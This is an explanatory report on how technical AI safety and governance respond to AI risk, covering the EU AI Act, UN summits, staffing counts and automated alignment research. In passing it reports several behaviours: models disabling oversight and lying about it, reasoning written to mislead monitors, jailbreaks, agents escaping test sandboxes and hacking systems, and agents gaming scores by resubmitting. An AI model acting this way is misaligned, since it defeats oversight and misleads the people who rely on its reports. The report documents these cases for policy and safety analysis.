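# Political and technical responses to AI risk: the EU AI Act, the United Nations and what technical safety leaves open

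## What technical safety work and governance each do

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI), and it is divided into technical safety and governance. Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and resist misuse. AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that determine who may build and use AI systems, and on what conditions. For example, an engineer does technical safety work by training a chatbot to refuse requests for nerve-gas recipes, while a parliament does governance by requiring the chatbot's maker to test those refusals and fining it if it skips the test.

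Work on AI risk began mainly among technical researchers. Governments have become more involved since 2023, through efforts including the European Union's AI Act and a United Nations process. People in the field disagree about how to divide the work between technical safety and governance. Much of the disagreement is about what engineers can do at each stage of a model's life, and which problems remain afterwards.

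### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, even the developers often cannot trace why a given input led to a given output.

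The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of an AI model into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Engineers can take safety measures at almost every stage. The report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and draws on research published before December 2025.

The work starts with developers gathering an immense number of examples from across the internet, then cleaning and filtering them. A model trained without virology papers will probably be worse at helping someone work with a pathogen, so filtering is a safety measure, and a fairly durable one. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data protected a model against later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But filters at this scale make mistakes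 and can remove useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind.

Pre-training comes next and takes most of the computing. For weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the network. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and if costs keep growing as they have since 2020, the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Engineers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Under some rules, regulators use the same number to decide which models need extra scrutiny. It is an imperfect proxy, and it has become less reliable now that developers also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer.

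Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, and post-training then shapes how that model behaves. Post-training is one of the main stages at which developers work on alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. But a rating is only a proxy for what people want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

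Alignment is only part of technical safety. A model aligned with its user would help a user who wanted to poison someone, so developers also train models to refuse some requests. They then test their own models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around these refusals, and train the models to resist the ones that work. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, and one crowdsourcing exercise collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

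After that the developer builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5, with an interface, web access and filters. Many safeguards, meaning technical measures that prevent or limit harmful behaviour or use of a model, are part of this surrounding system. A filter can block dangerous questions before they reach the model, or dangerous answers before they reach the user. A monitor can scan the intermediate reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, and flag signs of deception. But if developers train the model to write harmless-looking reasoning, it can learn to mislead instead. A sandbox can isolate an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions such as running code or browsing the web, from the outside world. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several and hope that one catches what another misses.

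Developers or outsiders evaluate a model before release, and sometimes after it, by testing what it can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are fixed sets of tasks. In others, called red-teaming, people improvise attacks on the model. It is hard to know how far to trust the results. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Others fine-tuned models to sound warm and found that they made errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, though their scores on standard tests barely differed from those of more reliable models. Models can also increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

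When releasing a model, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let users send in requests, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Keeping the weights on its servers means the filters stay on and the developer can repair faults later. Publishing them, which makes the model "open-weight", helps researchers and small firms, but it also lets anyone strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Theft has much the same effect as publication, so securing the weights is also a safety measure. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the company can continue to look for misuse, close accounts and update the system after release.

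### The tools of governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. This definition is broad enough to include a company's own safety policy. The tools available to governments take effect at quite different times.

The lightest duty is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish or hand over information, such as how it tested a model or what went wrong after release. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, works this way. Disclosure is meant to help outsiders, who mostly don't know what went into training or which problems turned up, while developers do. It doesn't directly change the model. A testing duty goes further and requires the developer to run evaluations, as the EU AI Act does for the most capable general-purpose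 models.

Licensing requires developers to get an authority's approval before they release a model, or even before they train it. A milder version only requires developers to register. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) warn in *Position* that badly designed registration or pre-market approval could burden research and favour large, established companies without making products safe.

Under a liability system, a developer can release what it likes but must pay if a court holds it responsible for harm, which in theory gives it a reason to be careful beforehand. In practice, the injured person has to trace the harm to something the developer did, and the developer may share responsibility with the firms that built and deployed the application and with the user. A draft EU directive, as it stood in 2024, would have made developers liable for foreseeable harm that probably resulted from a failure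 of care. A court can apply that rule only if there is a settled standard for careful AI development.

Most AI laws rely on standards, which are detailed specifications meant to turn a law's general wording into steps an engineer can follow. The bodies that write standards rely in turn on experts from industry. This reliance matters little when a standard covers how two devices exchange data, but it matters more when the standard determines how much testing a company has to pay for.

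National law alone leaves gaps, because a model trained in one country can do harm in another, and a firm that dislikes its government's rules can move. Treaties can help by binding states, but Bengio and colleagues list some of the drawbacks of coordination, including constraints on sovereignty, less room for countries to experiment, and long negotiations among governments with different values. A treaty on AI would also need verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement.

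### Four reasons why a risk remains

Technical work leaves risks open for different reasons, and the reason affects whether a law could help. The four classes below are this report's own, not a taxonomy the field uses.

1. Unsolved problems: nobody knows a reliable fix. In laboratory tests, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what they had done. Methods against such behaviour reduce it without eliminating it.
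2. Unused fixes: a fix exists, but it is costly and developers go without it. Developers could, with coordinated effort, add some protections against the theft of weights fairly quickly. Yet as of late 2025 several had made no public commitment on the security of their weights at all.
3. Uneven adoption: some developers use a fix, and other people's models lack it. A company can filter every request to the model on its own servers. A user whom it turns away can download an open-weight model and fine-tune the refusals out of it. In late 2025 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year.
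4. Intended harm: the system does what its owner wants, and other people suffer for it. Someone who runs an image generator in order to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent has no alignment problem. The victims bear the cost.

The classes describe why a risk remains, so the same kind of harm can appear in all of them. For example, a new jailbreak might get a well-guarded model to help with a biological weapon, because preventing such jailbreaks is an unsolved problem. A developer might skip filtering its training data because of the expense. A would-be attacker might avoid the filtered models and choose an open-weight one. A state weapons programme might train a model for the purpose. Better technical research could prevent the jailbreak, but it would not stop the weapons programme and might make the programme's model more reliable.

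Risks also move from one class to another. Once a laboratory finds a reliable fix for an unsolved problem, the remaining questions are who will pay for it and who will take the trouble to use it.

### Why a rule needs a test, and a test needs a rule

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to test whether its model could help a novice make a pathogen. The law is only as effective as the test, because if the test misses the ability, the developer has still complied, the regulator files the report, and the model is released.

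In *Position*, Reuel and colleagues compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of the research, and found that the policies required much more than existing tools could do. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art". For a wide range of risks no evaluation existed, and where one did, it was often uncertain whether it measured what it was meant to. The EU and the United States both required developers to report very large training runs, but nobody had a method of verifying that such a run was under way. Chinese rules required providers of recommendation algorithms to stop the spread of "negative information", although existing techniques could not guarantee that degree of control over outputs.

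Misjudging the technology can be fatal in other industries too. The same paper describes the Boeing 737 crashes, in which flight-control software was implicated. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand what the software could do. The regulator classed it as low-risk, so it did not examine the software more closely. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed, but a safety rule that sorts products by risk works only if someone can judge the risk.

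The comparison with policy dates from 2024, and the gap has not obviously narrowed since. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still found that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model performs in real-world use, and they judged that such testing had become harder.

Research in technical AI governance tries to close this gap. Reuel and colleagues define the field as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Safety researchers try to make the model itself less dangerous, while researchers in technical governance build what a regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner would need. They can track progress in video generation closely enough to see that deepfakes will soon call for rules, or work out which of several possible rules would be effective. They can also make a new rule feasible, for example by developing an evaluation that works without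 access to a model's internals, which would let outside auditors check more models.

Their catalogue of open problems sorts the field by six capacities, which people can apply to four targets: data, computing hardware, models and deployment.

| Capacity | What it allows | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Judging what a system can do and what effects it has | Making evaluations reliable |
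| Access | Letting outsiders study models and data | Opening training data to third parties without exposing private information |
| Verification | Checking what developers claim | Confirming where a chip is and what kind of computation it runs |
| Security | Protecting systems from theft and tampering | Building models that resist malicious modification |
| Operationalization | Turning legal goals into concrete procedures | Translating governance goals into requirements |
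| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and spreads | Predicting future developments and their impacts |

Even according to the paper, solving every problem in the catalogue would not solve governance. Some of the capacities conflict, since wide access to a model makes it harder to secure. Some could be abused. For example, hardware that reports on large training runs could also be used to spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work. And some questions, such as which countries get a say in international decisions, are not technical.

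Technical safety work also depends on governance, because developers may not run even a valid test unless they have to. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that an effective safeguard does not ensure safety by itself, because developers differ in whether and how they adopt it. A firm that delays a model for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and governments face similar competitive pressure when they see AI as a strategic asset. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. But a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly, and there is still no established way to check, before a model is released, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

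Rules can also improve the tests. Incident reports and compulsory disclosures show how models fail in actual use. Laboratory evaluations tend to miss these failures, and developers might otherwise keep them private. The laws requiring such reports and disclosures were so new at the start of 2026 that Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess their effect in detail.

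## How AI safety became a political question

Technical research on AI risk and governments' interest in it have grown over the same years, so the shift from engineering to politics that some people describe is a change in the proportion of each. The size of that change depends a good deal on who measures it.

### Staff, laws and speeches

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) estimated that the field had about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people in other roles, mostly policy, governance and advocacy. A September 2025 update estimated roughly 600 technical researchers and 500 people in other roles. By these estimates, the number of technical researchers doubled in three years, but their share of the field fell from three-quarters to a little over half.

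The fivefold growth in governance is probably an exaggeration. About 290 of the governance staff in the 2025 tally work at organisations that already existed in 2022. Some of those organisations will have hired since, but the later count also seems to have been more generous. For the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, a commenter on the 2022 estimate found five people on the relevant page and thought one of them did not work on safety. The 2025 tally gave the centre 25, and a member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned these risks. The technical count is probably too low, because it misses university researchers who work on safety without calling it that. One Berkeley centre put its own technical staff at about 18, while the tally listed 10. The direction of the change looks right, but the ratio is unreliable.

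The UK's AI Security Institute had the largest technical staff in the 2025 tally, an estimated 50 people. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had the largest governance staff, with 50 people. Neither government body existed in 2022. No state had a safety institute before November 2023. A year later nine countries and the EU belonged to an international network of institutes and similar offices.

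Funding is harder than staff to classify as political or technical. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The institute spends its budget largely on hiring engineers to test models, which is technical work that exists because politicians decided to fund it.

The United States passed 25 national AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, the most of any G20 country, according to *AI policy: how are governments responding*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index. South Korea came second with 17. US states passed laws much faster. An earlier edition of the index's policy chapter, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, counted one state law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. In 2025 the states passed 150.

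The number of AI laws is a poor measure of concern about safety, though. Our World in Data cautions in *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. California's SB 53 and a Utah law on mental-health chatbots each add one to a tally of state laws. Some of the laws limit regulation instead, such as Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, which protects people's right to own and use computing power without undue government restriction.

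The US Congress is also hearing from more witnesses about AI, and a growing share of them come from the companies it might regulate. According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), five AI-related witnesses testified at congressional hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37%, which made it the largest group, while the share from universities fell to 15%.

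Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI in their September speeches to the UN General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). In an interview with Goldberg for *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, he instead said that 135 countries had "mentioned AI, including its risks". He put the figure for 2025 at close to 50, so most of the rise came in a single year.

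Other counts of the speeches that mentioned AI vary. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, found AI in 128 of 194 speeches, up from only five speeches four years earlier, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) cites an analysis that found 122. Rahman also said that more delegations had discussed AI than climate change. A day later, his spokesperson gave preliminary figures that contradicted this, with more than 60% of speakers mentioning AI and nearly three-quarters mentioning climate.

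Speakers also mentioned AI for reasons other than safety. Many from poorer countries wanted a bigger say in the rules and a share of the benefits, as The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* describes. Still, in every one of these counts, AI went from a subject that almost nobody raised to one that most delegations raised.

### A problem for engineers

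Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the worry about AI its best-known early statement in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown. A machine much more capable than people could therefore be dangerous even if no one intended it to be. Bostrom called the task of preventing this the control problem, and most of his proposed solutions concerned design, such as how to confine a machine or which goals to give it. He also discussed politics, warning in a late chapter that teams racing each other would skimp on safety and recommending that they collaborate. But no such machine existed, so legislators had little to regulate.

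Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned the worry into problems that an ordinary machine-learning researcher could work on. Its main example is a cleaning robot. If its designers reward the robot for finishing quickly, it may knock over a vase on the way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may cover the mess up. It may try a wet mop on an electrical socket, and habits it learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office. Since nobody can check everything the robot does, it has to learn good behaviour from occasional feedback. These are all accidents, and the proposed remedies don't require government action.

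In 2018, before there was much demand for chatbots, the Oxford political scientist Allan Dafoe set out the political side of AI safety in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. He divided the subject into the technical landscape (what systems are coming, and how soon), the politics of AI (what firms and states want and how they will compete) and ideal governance (which institutions people should aim for). He argued that engineers could not make AI safe on their own, in large part because a company or country that fears losing a race may not use a safety fix it knows about.

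### The letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did more than any of these texts to bring the subject to politicians' attention, because politicians could try it themselves. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but the leading laboratories did not pause.

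In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, which made it easier to sign, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. A minister could dismiss the first letter as the work of outsiders and rivals, but it was harder to dismiss the same warning from the people building the systems.

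In September 2023, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that governments had to quickly understand AI and "seek to govern it", according to Global Issues' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* (2023). The summit he announced took place at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November, with about 150 participants. Business Recorder's *UN chief leads calls for ‘united’ response to AI threats* reported that it opened with a declaration in which 28 countries and the EU acknowledged a need for international action.

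The Bletchley summit's practical results were mostly technical. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several countries and companies agreed to state-led testing of new models before release. Britain launched its safety institute, and the countries present backed what became the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio. The British technology minister, Michelle Donelan, said the summit "isn't designed to produce a blueprint for global legislation", according to The Jordan Times.

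But the participants were already discussing legislation, and the UK government's summary contains early versions of much of the later argument about AI law. Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. One proposed that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, with "gates" to pass before deployment. Others wanted governments to start testing models early in training. Participants also disagreed about which harms to put first, and a number of them wanted as much effort to go into bias, false narratives and crime as into risks at the frontier.

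The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, also relied on voluntary promises. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks describing how they would measure severe risks and at what point they would refuse to develop or deploy a model.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changes course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is one of the oldest organisations in AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and it spent most of its history on theoretical research, much of it about how an advanced AI should reason and make decisions. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would take priority over research.

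MIRI's main research programme had stalled by 2020, and its leaders had come to think that the field was very unlikely to solve alignment before somebody built an AI smarter than people. The reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also shown that the public and officials were more willing to listen than MIRI had expected. MIRI therefore decided to argue for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI and so give alignment research more time.

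The 2025 staff tally shows the change in miniature. It has ten MIRI researchers in the technical list, with a closing date of 2024, and five MIRI staff in the other list, under advocacy. (MIRI also set up a team for technical governance, so it did not give up technical work altogether.)

Most technical researchers did not follow MIRI. The same tally shows the technical workforce growing by about 21% a year, with no sign of mass departures. MIRI's argument depends on its forecast that alignment research will arrive too late, so researchers who think the work is going reasonably well have much less reason to leave it for lobbying.

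### From Paris to the Security Council

Political support for AI safety weakened in February 2025. France named its summit in Paris the AI Action Summit, after Britain had called its earlier meeting the AI Safety Summit. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. According to Stanford HAI, the United States and Britain then declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had endorsed.

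What the British and American governments did at home is better evidence that governments had lost interest in safety than their two refusals, which people often cite together. Britain's refusal is weak evidence because its government complained that the text contained too little on global governance and national security. Within days of refusing, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. President Trump had already rescinded earlier federal directives on AI in January, and in December he issued an order meant to curb state AI laws.

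Elsewhere, governments made new rules in 2025. The EU AI Act's first prohibitions and its duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect. South Korea, Japan and Italy passed national AI laws, California passed SB 53, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*, co-chairs Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault wrote that governments had acted on AI, "but not in the same direction". They also found that these efforts had sovereignty in common, meaning a country's control over its own AI. A government can care about that control without caring much whether models are safe.

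In September 2025 more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and experts called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). The summit series continued in Delhi in February 2026 with the AI Impact Summit, where safety was one topic among many. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises one session, at which speakers discussed an international centre for responding to AI incidents and complained that countries managed the risks through a patchwork of non-binding measures.

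In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. When Goldberg asked what had prompted the UN and Barbados to call a special summit on AI safety that November, Gill pointed to incidents of this kind.

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Amodei, who had raised concerns about a cleaning robot in 2016, now ran Anthropic. He was at the Council with OpenAI's Sam Altman, urging governments to work together.

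Governments and industry are both divided over how to respond to AI risk. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, Trump had told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, and he has called the risks a "hoax". The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are urging a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press on.

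The incidents put AI safety back on the agenda and gave governments specific events to debate instead of forecasts, but did not settle what to do. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, complained to Boston 25 News that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had treated the issue like a science-fiction film, while Trump had treated it as nothing. He thought the interesting debate was about which mechanisms actually provide control over powerful systems.

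### Did safety researchers neglect politics?

Some safety researchers think their field engaged with politics much too late, and they partly blame a habit of avoiding the subject. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Politics Is the Mind-Killer* argued that people reason badly about politics because they judge arguments by which side they help. Many early safety researchers read him, and avoiding politics came to be considered polite.

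By 2025 critics inside the field were arguing that staying out of politics no longer made sense, even if it once had. They pointed to the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, the promises companies made in Seoul, and SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that passed the legislature in 2024 before the governor vetoed it. They asked colleagues who still preferred to stay out what they planned to do instead. One answer was that a careful company would build superhuman AI first and use it to stop everyone else. The critics thought this undemocratic and doubted that it would work. They also saw a shortage of people, since few technical researchers wanted to change careers and there was little advanced training for those who did.

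The charge is fair to many technical researchers but less fair to the field. Bostrom wrote about races to develop AI in 2014, Dafoe had a research agenda for AI governance by 2018, and social scientists have since produced a large literature on the subject that technical researchers don't always read. Regulation also depended on the technical work. A legislator who wanted to require safety tests in 2016 would have had hardly any to choose from. The EU AI Act now lists "alignment with human intent" among the issues that bear on systemic risk, which was possible only because researchers had worked out what alignment was.

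Some researchers stayed out of politics because they feared that AI safety would become a partisan cause. Trump's "hoax" remark is roughly what they were afraid of. But he reached that view after years in which most of the field had stayed out of politics, so it is hard to see what staying out longer would have prevented.

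## The case for technical work and voluntary rules

Some people would leave AI safety mainly to engineers and the companies that employ them. They point out that a legislature can require a model to resist jailbreaks, but someone still has to invent the method, most likely the people who train the model and watch it fail. The technology also changes quickly. Sensible rules written for the leading models of 2023 would have been designed for chatbots, but within three years the leading models were running code and using computers on their own. A company can revise its own policy in weeks, while a badly drafted law may last for decades. Early rules could also protect the companies that legislators want to restrain, because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than start-ups can. And if one country's rules are too strict, research may move to another.

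Supporters of technical work and voluntary rules can accept that AI is dangerous. They only have to believe that governments would, for now, handle the danger worse than developers do.

### Who prefers voluntary rules

The US administration bases its case mainly on competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump has said, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

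The administration has opposed even light state rules. A Utah bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. In February the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

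Since June 2026 the administration has wanted to see more of what developers are doing. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) traces this change to two directives that month. The first, an executive order of 2 June, asks developers to let the government examine advanced models before release. A draft had proposed 90 days of access. After objections from the industry and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, Trump signed a version with 30 days, PPC Land reported. The scheme is voluntary and its details are confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI regulation and innovation urged Trump to publish the details.

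Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia object mainly to slowing down. Both accepted some oversight when they signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He also stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports. Nvidia also has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, which would probably reduce sales of the chips it supplies for training models.

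The positions of OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify. Both companies welcomed the June order, according to Fortune (2026), but in September their chief executives asked the UN Security Council for international safety standards, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports.

Some scholars also question whether particular rules would reduce the harm they target. Their doubts have little to do with China or profits, and they support some rules themselves.

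### What technical work has delivered

Engineers have made real progress, including on the misuse of chatbots to make weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic began running some models with safeguards it calls ASL-3, which include filters called classifiers. Earlier that year, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had tested such classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, of which 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers made the system refuse very few additional harmless requests, but they required about 24% more computing. Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers.

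*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find new ways to train misbehaviour out of a model. The study, published in August 2026 and produced by Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covered ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks already measure, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, hallucination, compliance with jailbreaks, and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading.

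For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, and use it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent shared the result with the other four. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

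The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If training raised a model's score on a benchmark from 60% to 80%, for example, it closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve.

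On all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvements were often partial. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

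Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The human researchers wrote their proposals without seeing any results and had no chance to improve them, while the agents tried one method after another. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might also have done better. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, against $150 an hour for a human researcher.

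In a smaller experiment closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the audit covered only the ten failures, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

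All this depends on having a benchmark to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated research on those tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that is not aligned. Even on the easier, measurable tasks, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

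Still, the study is good evidence that researchers can make quick progress on a failure once they can measure it. It also weakens the complaint that safety rules must be expensive. If a developer can apply a fix in half an hour on one chip, a rule requiring it would cost little, at least for small models.

### The argument against early regulation

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) make a more careful argument against early regulation than most politicians do. Their policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, summarises a longer paper, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They argue that a rule can fail much as a badly trained model does, by targeting a poor proxy for what people want. It may leave the original harm in place, or reduce it while damaging something else people value. For example, US guidance encourages employers to select protected groups at a rate at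 least 80% of the majority's. If a company made this a strict rule in a hiring algorithm, the algorithm might amount to a quota, which US discrimination law disfavours.

Disclosure rules can conflict with privacy. To report whether a system treats different groups fairly, a developer needs to know who belongs to which group, but rules that minimize the collection of personal data may stop it from finding out. US federal agencies have had this problem with legally required equity assessments. Guha and colleagues want governments to have more information, but they doubt that a general demand for transparency is the best way to get it.

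A registration scheme requires regulators to decide which models it covers and when an updated model counts as a new one. A threshold based on training compute or model size would miss small but powerful models. Developers could also evade it by building several models just below the threshold and combining their outputs.

Licensing would require much more of the government. An agency would need staff, criteria for applicants and standards for testing models before release, which could take years to set up. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States were choosing government jobs at the time. A new agency would also have to share authority with the many agencies that already regulate AI in medicine, housing, finance and elsewhere. The cost of a licence would fall hardest on small developers. Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, and Guha and colleagues warn that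 companies that support licensing may gain from it.

If the standards are vague and the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest and a strong incentive to approve the product. Certification would then make the public no safer.

The staffing problem now looks solvable, since Britain's institute hired dozens of technical staff once the government funded it. The objection to licensing still seems strong, because an agency cannot sensibly refuse a licence without a reliable test of whether the model is dangerous, and evaluations often can't provide one. Some risks are also better addressed by regulating something other than the model. Guha and colleagues suggest that, to prevent biological attacks, governments could tighten the regulation of laboratories that supply the means of making a weapon.

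The paper gives little support to people who oppose all AI regulation. It recommends a system for reporting harmful incidents, which could be compulsory, along with government oversight of private auditors and more power for existing agencies. It even describes a use for light registration, which would show regulators which other models might share a fault. The Utah bill that the White House called unfixable mostly required safety plans and incident reports, so it was much closer to these recommendations than to the licensing scheme the paper criticises.

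### What compliance would cost

Good estimates of compliance costs are scarce, and the most prominent number in the American debate is mainly a forecast of economic growth. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the group's chief economist expects because businesses would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

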